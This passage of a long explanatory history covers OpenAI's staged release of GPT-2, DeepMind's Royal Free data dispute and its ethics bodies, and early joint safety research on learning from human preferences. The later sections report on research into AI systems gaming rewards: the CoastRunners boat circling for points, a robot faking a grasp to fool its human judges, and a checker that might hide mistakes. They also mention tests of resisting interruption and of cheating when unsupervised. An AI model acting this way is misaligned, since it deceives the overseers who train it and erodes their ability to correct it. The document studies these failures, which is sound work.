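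This was a fair criticism of the February announcement. The surveys, the partners' studies and most of the work on detection came later, so OpenAI gathered much of its published evidence after making the decision that evidence was supposed to inform. A student who later spoke with staff believed they had discussed the matter far more than their post suggested, but outsiders cannot evaluate those discussions because they have not been published.

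Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, recalls that other critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the model's abilities to win headlines. Clark told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI had led with the model's dangers because reporters thought such risks received too little coverage. He hoped a better discussion would follow. Brundage added that researchers had withheld models before, but that OpenAI differed in openly giving misuse as its reason and trying to establish this as a norm. Judging by the headlines, Clark's plan got the subject covered, though not always in the way he wanted.

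Withholding the model also hindered science. EFF pointed out that Google had published its language model BERT less than six months earlier, and that researchers had already built a great deal on it. EFF also feared that other companies would follow OpenAI's example, which could give them the excuse for commercial secrecy that the malicious use report had warned about. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an open letter in the AI magazine The Gradient, urged OpenAI to release everything. The Gradient also published *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that progress in AI would be sustainable only if researchers considered misuse before release.

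OpenAI partly addressed the objection about science. It gave its partners access to the model and, in May, published about 250,000 samples of GPT-2's output for each version and setting. Researchers could use these to study bias and detection without having the model. But only the partners OpenAI chose could retrain the larger versions or test them on new prompts.

EFF also rejected OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure", which comes from the same computer security practice that the malicious use report had cited. With GPT-2, there was no software maker to warn and no fix to wait for. EFF added that OpenAI had set no date for releasing the full model. The staged plan partly addressed the lack of a date. The delay also gave researchers time to work on detectors, but these were still inadequate when OpenAI published the full model.

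### Two attempts to rebuild the model

EFF warned that powerful organisations could reproduce GPT-2 whatever OpenAI did. Within months, students were reproducing it. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, described training his own 1.5-billion-parameter version in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. He had never worked with this kind of model before. He spent about 200 hours and between €600 and €800 of his own money on the project, and a Google programme for researchers gave him free use of its specialised chips. He did most of the work in April and May 2019, and the final training run took about a week.

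Leahy announced that he would publish the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to, and he explained his reasons for publishing in a long essay. Clark and two of OpenAI's technical staff, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, talked to him for about an hour. He found them respectful and learned more about the possible dangers, but was still not convinced. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety.

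Leahy was persuaded that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers would need to be used to delaying a release when a colleague had safety concerns. If they ridiculed or overtook anyone who waited, everyone would learn to rush. He still held most of his original views about GPT-2 itself.

His decision had little direct effect on safety, because his model turned out to be weaker than the smallest version OpenAI had published. Some commenters thought this made it easier for him to withhold the model, and that attention from well-known researchers had flattered him. But the meeting with OpenAI, which would have been the most flattering part, had not changed his mind. The episode is reasonable evidence that the policy team's norm could persuade a critic who was willing to listen.

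Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released a model with 1.5 billion parameters in August, soon after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter version. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues wrote that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, and that they had copied it without any experience in language modelling. Google gave them free computing power, which they valued at about $50,000. On most standard tests their model performed about as well as OpenAI's. They had tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with questions about the model, without success.

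They justified publishing by arguing that other people could build the same model, and that large language models were the best tools for detecting text from such models, so withholding one mostly hurt the defenders. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI's policy slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. There was good evidence for the point about detection. In its developers' tests, GROVER, a model for writing fake news, recognised its own articles with 92% accuracy, while the best other detectors managed 73%.

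By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, but none had yet published a full-size version. Its strategy therefore delayed public access to such a model by about six months. It is hard to judge what the delay prevented. By November, more than two months after the Brown students' release, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, so an earlier release might have done little harm. But two months is a short time to notice misuse, and few people outside the field could yet run such a model easily.

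OpenWebText, the collection of web pages the two students had made to replace OpenAI's training data, remained in use long after the dispute. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that people were downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month. The cost of training also fell steeply. By May 2024 anyone could train a model like the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for about $20, according to Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*.

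### What other developers did

In the spring and summer of 2019, several developers followed OpenAI in holding back their largest models. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, which made GROVER, withheld its larger versions at first and studied how to detect articles it generated. Hugging Face, a company that makes language software, released a conversational program using GPT-2, discussed the ethics of the release and withheld its largest model. AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, and pointed out that this matched the size of the GPT-2 and GROVER versions already available. Other developers used OpenAI's largest public model as a reference point, so each OpenAI release probably also made it easier for them to publish a model of the same size.

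The agreement did not last. In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a language model with 1.63 billion parameters, slightly more than the full GPT-2. Its researchers had also reviewed the risks before release, consulting outside experts that included the Partnership on AI, but they decided to publish the model, arguing that openness was central to science. They attached a code of conduct for users. In October Google published T5, a much larger model with 11 billion parameters.

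Developers who wanted to coordinate found it awkward. OpenAI reported that it was often unclear whom to contact at another organisation, and that a useful conversation meant revealing details of unpublished systems. Its *Release Strategies* report recommended better communication channels between organisations, shared methods for weighing the benefits and risks of a release, and ways for outside researchers to take part in the analysis. Competition law, which Askell and colleagues had discussed in their paper on cooperation, may also have made coordination harder, since rivals were talking about when to release their products.

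The Partnership on AI, which both laboratories had joined by 2017, gave the discussion a more permanent place. It held a dinner with OpenAI in March 2019 and published a summary of the conversation. In June the two began working on questions that researchers could ask themselves before publishing, which grew into a project called Responsible Publication Norms for Machine Learning. In its 2021 recommendations, the project asked researchers to disclose more about the possible effects of their work, heads of laboratories to review those effects earlier in a project, and conferences to consider them when selecting papers.

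Peter Eckersley, the Partnership's research director, called the GPT-2 release "a useful experiment" because the debate had brought out details that developers needed to get right. OpenAI was a member of the Partnership and worked with it on the project, so he was not a neutral judge. In June 2019, DeepMind mentioned GPT-2 while discussing its own research on generative models. It said that publication norms mattered for such systems but did not commit to staging any release.

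Shevlane gives a more independent assessment in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers between 2019 and 2021. He compares the GPT-2 release with two later attempts to control how researchers share their work: OpenAI's restricted access to GPT-3, and ethics rules at AI conferences. He concludes that there were some minor successes, but that progress was slow and met resistance. The scientific field was a weak basis for new rules because researchers expected to share their models and gained status by publishing, and no one had authority over all of them. The Brown students could ignore OpenAI's norm without harming themselves, and get credit for it.

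OpenAI did not repeat the staged release with its next model, GPT-3. From June 2020 it offered access through an online service and kept the model on its own computers, the option that the 2018 malicious use report had called central access. This lets the developer watch for misuse and cut off a customer, whereas nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. It also lets the developer charge for use, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to safety. DeepMind and Google also cited possible misuse when they withheld large language models in the following years, and they had commercial reasons for secrecy as well.

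Two years later, OpenAI concluded from its experience with the service that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. This supports learning from real use, since OpenAI's 2019 list of dangers came mainly from its staff's expectations.

### The dispute over the precedent in 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI reinterpreted the GPT-2 release in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company wrote that it had once expected AGI to come as a sudden leap from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. A laboratory that expects such a leap can only practise for it by treating its current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI said was how it had approached GPT-2. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, a laboratory makes the next system safe by learning from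 how people use the current one, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment.

Brundage, who had left OpenAI the year before, accused the company on X of rewriting history. He wrote that the GPT-2 release had been entirely consistent with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had published the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one. He added that many security experts had thanked the team for its caution, and that none of it had depended on AGI arriving suddenly. He praised most of OpenAI's document but feared that the passage on GPT-2 would encourage people to dismiss concerns as alarmist and keep releasing systems until there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

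OpenAI stated that it had "initially" withheld GPT-2 because of concerns about malicious applications, which matches the 2019 announcement. Nolan took the document to mean that the early critics had been right and the fears overblown, but OpenAI did not say so. Elsewhere in the document, it acknowledged that the risks of a future model might become unacceptable, and that it might then restrict the model to trusted users or a controlled setting.

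The wording of the passage also varies. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a version in which the caution was "disproportionate" rather than "outsized" and the word "initially" is missing. "Disproportionate" suggests a mistake more strongly. Fortune's article of 7 March already had "outsized", so OpenAI may have softened the passage soon after publishing it, but it is unclear when or why the text changed.

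The evidence from 2019 favours Brundage on the question of sudden AGI. The February announcement is about fake news, impersonation and spam, and does not mention a leap to AGI. On the same day, Brundage told 80,000 Hours that people had been too confident in thinking AI would be unimportant until it suddenly became hugely important, and that the evidence pointed to "a more sort of gradual world". He said this six years before the dispute, so he could not have shaped the remark to fit it. However, the remark shows only what he thought, and others involved in the decision may have expected a leap.

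OpenAI had a stronger case when it described the release as practice. In 2019 it had called the decision an experiment and said that the field would eventually need publication norms, and Leahy withheld his model because he accepted that argument. But a laboratory can have good reason to practise even if it expects gradual progress, because people may need time to agree on norms and the next model may be more dangerous than the current one.

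Brundage's claim that the release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment goes too far. In February, OpenAI had not announced any further releases, and it adopted the staged plan three months later. Staged release and iterative deployment also differ in what a developer can undo. When OpenAI finds misuse of a model it runs on its own computers, it can change or withdraw the model. After publishing a version of GPT-2, it could only withhold the next one. This is a reason to be more cautious with downloadable models, however gradually AI improves.

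Mowshowitz argued that the fears about GPT-2 seem silly only in hindsight, because nobody in February 2019 knew what people would do with such a model. Clark, who had since moved to the AI company Anthropic, was more critical of his own judgement. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes an essay in which Clark compared predicting AI's effects to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing badly wrong. Clark thought using imagined future risks to justify present policy was a big problem, but he still supported the 2019 recommendation that governments monitor AI's effects more systematically.

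OpenAI has continued to defend iterative deployment since the dispute. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff tried out a model for long tasks internally and saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, developed new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It said the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment, although in this case the method included withholding a model until staff understood it better.

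## Regulators, reviewers and reporters on DeepMind's ethics arrangements

Much of the evidence about DeepMind's best-documented dispute, over a hospital app, comes from outsiders, whereas OpenAI's own staff wrote most of the public record on GPT-2. Two public officials examined how DeepMind had obtained patients' records, a panel of outside reviewers reported on its health division, and journalists later investigated the secret ethics board promised when Google bought the company. Their accounts help show which of DeepMind's ethical commitments anyone could enforce.

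### The Royal Free case

DeepMind began working with the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs public hospitals, in July 2015, after clinicians there approached it. The company started with acute kidney injury, sudden kidney damage that affects 13% to 18% of people admitted to hospital and can be fatal. The condition has no symptoms at first, so doctors rely on blood tests, but hours or days could pass before they had time to check the results. DeepMind built Streams, an app that alerts a clinician's phone when a result suggests kidney injury. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) explained in its first annual report that Streams applied a standard NHS algorithm and did not use machine learning. The dispute was therefore about access to medical records rather than machine learning.

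The Trust signed a data agreement with Google UK Limited on 30 September 2015, according to Inside Privacy's *UK Hospital DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection Law*. In October and November, the Trust sent DeepMind five years of confidential, identifiable records on about 1.6 million patients, whether or not they had kidney trouble, so that DeepMind could test the app. A live feed then supplied data until 29 September 2017, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (2024).

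New Scientist published a critical article about the arrangement in April 2016. That June, the privacy campaign group medConfidential complained to the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, and the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of health records. In November the Trust and DeepMind replaced the first agreement with a more detailed one, which DeepMind published.

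The main legal question was whether patients had consented. Hospitals share records with the people treating a patient without asking each time, because patients expect it, which lawyers call implied consent. Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, wrote to the Trust in *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016) that implied consent covers only direct care that patients would reasonably expect. She argued that developing a new technology is not direct care, even if doctors will later use it to treat people. She did not believe that patients would have expected the Trust to share their records with DeepMind.

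The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, announced on 3 July 2017 that the Trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act, partly because it had not adequately told patients how it would use their records. She made no such finding against DeepMind. In her letter to the Trust, quoted in A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, she described the Trust as the data controller, which decides how to use the data, and DeepMind as a data processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf. Legal responsibility therefore lay with the Trust. The title of medConfidential's press release, *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law* (2017), is accurate about the deal but could mislead readers about who was at fault.

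Denham did not fine the Trust, although the law allowed fines of up to £500,000. She asked it to sign an undertaking with four commitments, which ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) lists:

- Establish a proper legal basis for the project and any future trials.
- Explain how it would meet its duty of confidence to patients in future trials.
- Assess the effects on privacy.
- Commission an audit and share the results with her.

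The Trust could keep using Streams in the meantime.

Suleyman and King (2017) responded for DeepMind the same day in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned*. They pointed out that the finding was about the Trust but accepted some blame. They wrote that DeepMind had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its rules on patient data. It had concentrated on tools that nurses and doctors wanted, and had not seen that its work should be accountable to patients and the public. "We got that wrong, and we need to do better," they wrote. They also regretted the vague first contract and the failure to publicise the project in 2015. They candidly admitted poor judgement but did not concede that DeepMind had broken the law.

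The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and concluded in 2018 that the Trust's use of Streams was lawful, though it recommended improvements. In August, Denham asked Caldicott for her views on how the auditors had treated patient confidentiality. In *Common law duty of confidentiality*, Denham (2018) wrote that she understood Caldicott's opinion "might be quite different" from the auditors', and that she knew of no guidance on how hospitals could introduce such technology without breaching confidence. Her office closed the matter in July 2019, according to Royal Free London.

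One patient, Andrew Prismall, sued Google and DeepMind in 2022 on behalf of the 1.6 million. The companies defeated his attempt to revive the case in December 2024 (Claims Journal, 2024). Neither the regulator nor the courts ruled against DeepMind over the episode that did most to damage its reputation for ethics.

### The independent reviewers

A panel of nine unpaid outsiders scrutinised DeepMind Health, the division behind Streams. King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, dated the panel to the division's launch in February 2016, and the panel's own reports agree. But Science Media Centre's *Launch of report from DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel* says that DeepMind asked the members to serve in June 2016, in response to criticism. Both could be true if DeepMind announced the panel before it had recruited everyone. The timing matters because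 Suleyman and King wrote that they had invited the reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism". Even on DeepMind's dates, the New Scientist article came only about two months after the February launch.

Suleyman chose the reviewers. He said he had not known any of them and wanted people who could be angry and critical. They elected Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, as chair. They signed no confidentiality agreements, could speak to the press freely, and read DeepMind's contracts in full. They could also hire any expert without DeepMind's approval. They were required only to publish an annual report. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year and agreed to cover the difference when they spent £59,315 in the first year. Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society told the Science Media Centre that other companies with sensitive data should follow DeepMind's example.

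The reviewers used this freedom to commission a security firm, which found 11 weaknesses in DeepMind's systems, ten minor and one of medium severity. An ergonomics specialist found that clinicians could not work the app in surgical gloves. The reviewers also paid for a legal opinion from Peter Wainman of the law firm Mills & Reeve. He found no evidence that DeepMind had broken its contracts or breached confidence, but he thought it had done too little to calm fears that Google would combine the records with its own data.

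In their July 2017 report, the reviewers criticised the first Royal Free agreement for lacking clarity and DeepMind for neglecting the wider public. They worried that staff at other hospitals might see Streams as "parachuted in" because those staff would have had no part in designing it. The reviewers left the lawfulness of the data transfer to the regulators because they had no authority over the Trust and did not want to prejudice the official investigation. This was a large omission, since they called the use of patient data the most important question before them.

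In its second report, published in June 2018, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) examined DeepMind's commercial position more closely and drew up 12 principles that went beyond the company's legal obligations. For example, DeepMind should not make excessive profits from public services or lock hospitals into its products, and its staff should be able to raise concerns without fear. DeepMind agreed to let the panel judge it by these principles every year.

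The reviewers could not tell how DeepMind Health meant to make money. They suggested that it might accept losses in Britain and profit abroad, or that it might exist to promote Google's cloud storage. They saw no sign that it planned to sell patients' data, and its contracts restricted how it could use the data. But they thought the public would suspect a hidden motive until DeepMind explained its plans.

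The reviewers also asked whether DeepMind Health could keep its promises if its owner, Alphabet, told it to break them, or if a new chief executive took over. The law and the contracts would still apply, but much of what DeepMind had promised went beyond both. The reviewers urged it to find ways to make those additional promises last. DeepMind's website promised that data would never be connected to Google accounts or services, yet its breast cancer project was going to use Google's cloud. The reviewers thought the cloud was secure but could see why someone might consider the promise broken.

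The panel's independence had limits. In 2017 its members asked for a fee, because the work was too heavy for volunteers, and said that payment should come with a more independent way of appointing members. By 2018 they had agreed a fee of £6,157 a year, but Suleyman, the DeepMind head of applied AI whose work they were reviewing, still made the final decision on new members. The panel also agreed to give DeepMind five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report.

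Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843, that one reviewer, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight. Bracken had asked Suleyman to give members the powers of non-executive directors, who sit on a company's board and can hold its managers to account. Hodson's sources said that Suleyman scoffed, but DeepMind had "no recollection" of the incident. The 2018 report confirms that Bracken left but gives no reason. Huppert defended the arrangement, arguing that the freedom to speak publicly was more radical than the powers Bracken had wanted.

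Huppert had a point, because non-executive directors normally have to keep a company's secrets. But publicity works only if the company cares enough about its reputation to change course. In November 2018, five months after the reviewers had asked whether DeepMind could keep its promises if Alphabet decided otherwise, DeepMind announced that Streams and its team would move to Google. It gave its partner hospitals three days' notice, according to freedom of information documents cited by Hodson. The panel ended with the move.

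Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". Hodson thought this promise seemed to have been broken, because Streams was becoming a Google service. DeepMind replied that Google still could not use the data for its other products, and that no hospital's contract would move without the hospital's consent. The reviewers had no say in the move. The Royal Free signed new agreements with Google Health UK in September 2019, ten months after the announcement.

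### The ethics board promised in 2014

Neither Google nor DeepMind has published the terms, minutes or decisions of the secret ethics board, which Suleyman said dealt with AGI. Accounts of how it worked therefore depend on people's recollections.

Hodson gives the most detailed account. A person familiar with the sale told him that Google and DeepMind had signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, in the year before the sale, and that senior London barristers had drafted it. If DeepMind created AGI, the agreement would give the Ethics Board control of the core technology, and Google could not simply take it. Another source told Hodson that DeepMind's three founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, all sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, but said that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.

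Hodson interviewed 25 people, most of them anonymously, but his central claim about the contract's legal force rests on one source. If that source was right, the contract was the only one of DeepMind's internal ethics arrangements with legal force. It covered only a technology that did not exist, which may be why it did not stop Google from taking over Streams. If the founders sat on the board, the contract would mainly have protected DeepMind from Google, and would have done much less to protect outsiders from the founders' own mistakes.

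Later accounts add more about the founders' motives than about how the board worked. Reuters (2025) spoke to ten people who said that Hassabis and his co-founders had tried to shield DeepMind from corporate interference after the sale. They said Hassabis worked for several years to separate it from Google or at least secure its independence. Several believed he thought AI would be developed responsibly only if DeepMind were free of Google's need for profit. Google replied that DeepMind had looked for the structure that best suited its goals, and that this changed over time. The founders' long effort suggests they did not consider the 2014 agreement sufficient, although they may simply have wanted independence for the whole company as well as control over AGI.

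Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. Based on the book, the LessWrong post *Book review* describes Suleyman as the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board. Mallaby's interviews can reveal what Hassabis wanted, but Hassabis was describing events from about a decade earlier in which he had a large stake. Without minutes, nobody outside can tell whether the board ever reviewed any research or what would have happened if it had objected.

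### Where Ethics and Society fitted

The table compares Ethics and Society with the other bodies.

| Body | Remit | Independence | Publication | Power to stop a project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner | Compliance with data protection law | Public regulator | Published her finding and her letter to the Trust | Could take enforcement action over unlawful use of data, but let Streams continue |
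| Health reviewers | DeepMind Health | Outsiders; Suleyman appointed them and DeepMind paid their costs | Two annual reports | None |
| Ethics board | AGI | Secret; the founders reportedly sat on it | None | Control of AGI technology, according to Hodson's source |
| Ethics and Society | Social effects and ethics of AI | DeepMind employees, with outside Fellows as advisers | Promised to publish all its research | None announced |

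The health reviewers are the most useful comparison for Ethics and Society, because Suleyman set up both. The reviewers had a right to inspect one part of the business and criticise it publicly. Ethics and Society covered far more subjects, but DeepMind announced no similar right for the unit's staff or Fellows. The Verge (2017) reported that the unit's researchers would work in parallel with the people building DeepMind's products and would not help create them.

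DeepMind may have created the unit because of what it learned from the Royal Free dispute. Suleyman and King admitted in July 2017 that they had left the public out, and three months later DeepMind launched the unit, which later paid for citizens' juries and public discussions. But the unit reportedly took 18 months to prepare, so planning would have started in about April 2016, long before the commissioner's ruling. The New Scientist article appeared that month and could have prompted the unit, but "18 months" is a round figure, and planning may have started before or after the article. If DeepMind's own dates are correct, it had also created the health panel by then, so its leaders were already interested in outside scrutiny before the dispute began.

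The research unit had no role in products, so it probably would not have caught any of the problems at the Royal Free. The Trust lacked a valid legal basis for sharing the records, patients did not know about the sharing, and the contract was vague. DeepMind addressed these problems by signing better contracts, publishing them, and hiring an information governance specialist for the health division. The dispute more plausibly influenced the unit's interest in public debate than the decision to create it.

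A less charitable explanation is that DeepMind offered research and discussion in place of binding oversight. Bracken's story supports this. If Hodson's sources were right, Suleyman rejected formal powers for the health reviewers two months after launching a unit that also lacked them. DeepMind could show the public a research programme with famous advisers while the one body that reportedly had legal power stayed secret.

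Ethics and Society did not replace any of the other bodies. The health reviewers continued for another year, until Google took over the health work and ended their role. People who spoke to Hodson and Reuters said DeepMind's founders spent years trying to impose binding rules on Google. If so, the founders did not oppose binding rules in general, but they seem to have been less willing to let outsiders bind DeepMind itself. Ethics and Society fits that pattern because it was another voluntary arrangement, and DeepMind's managers were free to ignore its advice.

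## Staff and author lists: policy beside technical safety

Besides Ethics and Society, DeepMind had a technical safety team that also studied the risks of AI. OpenAI had a technical safety team too. At both laboratories, the technical safety researchers and the policy or ethics staff were mostly different people who wrote different papers, though at OpenAI the two groups sometimes wrote together. The DeepMind and OpenAI safety teams also published research with each other. Evidence of similar cooperation between the two laboratories' policy teams is harder to find.

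### OpenAI's safety team

In August 2016 OpenAI introduced Dario Amodei and Jack Clark in the same staff announcement. It gave Clark a job title and four duties, but described Amodei only by his past work, which included a speech recognition system, a job at Google Brain and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The announcement did not mention a safety team, but by 2017 Amodei was leading safety research at OpenAI, according to Kahn's *DeepMind Has Simple Tests That Might Prevent Elon Musk’s AI Apocalypse* (2017).

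According to OpenAI's *Team update*, Paul Christiano, who had also co-written *Concrete Problems*, had gone from intern to full-time employee by January 2017, when OpenAI had 45 staff. John Schulman already worked there, so OpenAI now employed three of that paper's six authors. Geoffrey Irving, another OpenAI safety researcher, showed safety and policy as separate divisions in his 2019 slides.

Clark and Amodei wrote about safety together within four months of the staff announcement. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), they described a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The aim is to finish the race quickly, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's staff had assumed that a high score would mean a good race, but the program found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit three targets each time they reappeared.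 Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

This post is only weak evidence that policy staff did safety research. Clark had written about AI for general readers as a journalist, and his duties included communications, so he may have joined mainly to help explain the problem.

The safety team spent the next two years on ways to teach a system goals that are hard to write down as a formula. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) gives three examples of this research:

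- Learning from human preferences: people compare examples of a system's behaviour, and the system learns what they want from their choices.
- Debate: a person judges an argument between two AI systems.
- Iterated amplification: people break a hard question into easier ones, and a system learns to give answers consistent with that breakdown.

### DeepMind's safety team

DeepMind had a safety group by 2016, when Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega joined it. Business Insider reported their arrival but could not establish when DeepMind had formed the group. All three were technical researchers. Krakovna had a doctorate in statistics, Ortega had one in machine learning, and Leike studied how to give learning systems good objectives.

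They also had links to people who worked on broader questions. Krakovna had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which hosted the open letter on research priorities for AI. Leike was a research associate at the Oxford institute led by Nick Bostrom, who later became a Fellow of Ethics and Society.

In November 2017 the team published a set of tests for safe behaviour. In *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) described the tests as nine small simulated worlds, each laid out on a grid like a chessboard. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the paper that introduced them, the researchers gave each world a reward that the AI system could see and a second score, hidden from the system, that measured whether it behaved as its designers wanted.

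The two scores let the researchers separate two kinds of failure. If a robot breaks a vase because its reward leaves out damage that the hidden score counts, it has a specification problem. If the two scores match but the robot fails when the room changes, it has a robustness problem. The tests also covered whether a system lets people interrupt it and whether it cheats when unsupervised.

In its review of 2017, DeepMind presented this safety team and Ethics and Society as separate efforts. It described the safety team as "established" and the launch of the ethics unit as "another step", and justified both by saying that it had to take responsibility for the ethical and social impact of its research. The safety team was to develop practical methods, while the ethics unit would study AI's effects on the world. DeepMind mentioned no joint project, though a short review of a whole year could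 easily have left one out.

### A joint paper on human preferences

By then the two laboratories' safety teams had already worked together. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, June 2017) showed how people could train an AI system without writing a formula for its goal. Of its six authors, Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown worked at OpenAI, while Leike, Miljan Martic and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg worked at DeepMind.

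The paper concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. A programmer usually writes the rule for the reward, which is how the boat in CoastRunners went wrong. Christiano and colleagues had the system learn the rule from people's choices in three steps:

1. The system acts in a game or simulation and tries to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
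2. A person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair. The person can also call a tie or decline to compare them.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, changes its predictions to fit the person's choices.

All three steps continue at the same time, so the person keeps judging new behaviour as the system improves.

The reward model assigns a reward to each moment of a clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards for two clips, the probability that a person will prefer clip 1 is

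P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the totals are 3 and 2, the model gives a 73% chance that the person will choose clip 1. During training, the model receives a penalty of −log(P), where P is the probability it gave to the choice the person made. The penalty is about 0.31 if the person chooses clip 1 and 1.31 if the person chooses clip 2, so surprising choices change the model more. The researchers also assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, because people occasionally make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. This lowers the 73% to about 71%.

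In eight simulated robot tasks, the system needed only 700 comparisons to come close to the results of ordinary training with the true reward. The results were more mixed in seven Atari games, where people made 5,500 comparisons. The system beat a standard method at Enduro, a driving game, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. It never got beyond the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

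The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made score, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI staff then spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, which produced a less elegant backflip, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Christiano and colleagues estimated that a typical Atari game cost about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of human work at the US minimum wage.

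But a system trained this way learns to do what looks right to a person. One simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding lines that helped people judge depth. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and hit the ball back and forth endlessly.

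Kahn also raised the concern that a system trained to satisfy a teacher might miss useful solutions people would not think of. Amodei told him that human coaches might still be a better way to ensure safety in complex environments. The concern is weaker when people judge only results, because they can recognise a good solution they could not have invented.

The paper was a technical safety project at both labs. OpenAI wrote that it had worked with "DeepMind's safety team" and that the post represented its own safety team's work. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote in DeepMind's account, *Learning through human feedback*, that safety research needed to be open and collaborative so that as many people as possible would adopt the best practices. Some outsiders confused the subject with policy. The trade publication AI Business, for example, ran the story as *OpenAI & DeepMind Team Up on AI Regulation*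 (2017), although the method is for training AI systems, not regulating them.

The cooperation continued with a 2018 paper on learning from preferences and demonstrations in Atari games, written by Leike and Legg from DeepMind, Irving and Amodei from OpenAI, and Borja Ibarz and Tobias Pohlen. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) lists all six in its references.

The policy teams' main publications include no obvious equivalent of the joint safety papers. OpenAI's papers on cooperation and regulatory markets have no authors from DeepMind, and DeepMind's Iason Gabriel was the only author of his paper on values. Gabriel did thank OpenAI's Miles Brundage for comments, though, and both laboratories belonged to the Partnership on AI. The teams may also have worked together without producing a joint paper. Timing could explain part of the difference, since DeepMind opened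 Ethics and Society four months after the first joint safety paper.

### Whose preferences should count

The method leaves open whose preferences a system should learn. DeepMind's safety researchers explicitly set this question aside in their next major research agenda, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). They asked how to create systems that act as their users intend, and proposed developing the 2017 approach further by learning a reward from a person's feedback and then training a system to earn it.

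"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" rests on two assumptions. One is that a system can learn people's intentions accurately enough, since most people manage to understand one another's. The other is that judging a result is often easier than producing it. If both hold, a person could train a system to do things that the person cannot.

Some results are too complicated for anyone to judge alone, so Leike and colleagues proposed using earlier systems to help people judge later ones. For instance, a person who wants a system to write scientific reports might first train a simpler system to check calculations, then use it when judging the reports. The person could repeat this with harder tasks. But if the calculation checker had learned to hide mistakes, the person might unknowingly reward bad reports. Leike and colleagues said this research direction might fail, and suggested testing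 systems and examining their internal workings before trusting them.

They did not consider how to combine the preferences of different users or when a system should disobey. They called these questions obviously important but limited the paper to one system with one user. They argued that their method would work with any ethical theory or legal framework if people could give enough feedback.

Some of these questions belonged to Ethics and Society's theme of AI morality and values, and Gabriel took them up in his paper. If he was right that a training method can favour some values over others, the two groups needed to examine the same methods together as well as divide up the questions. The exclusion by Leike and colleagues shows how they limited one paper, but not how often they talked to the ethics staff.

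### An experiment on human judges

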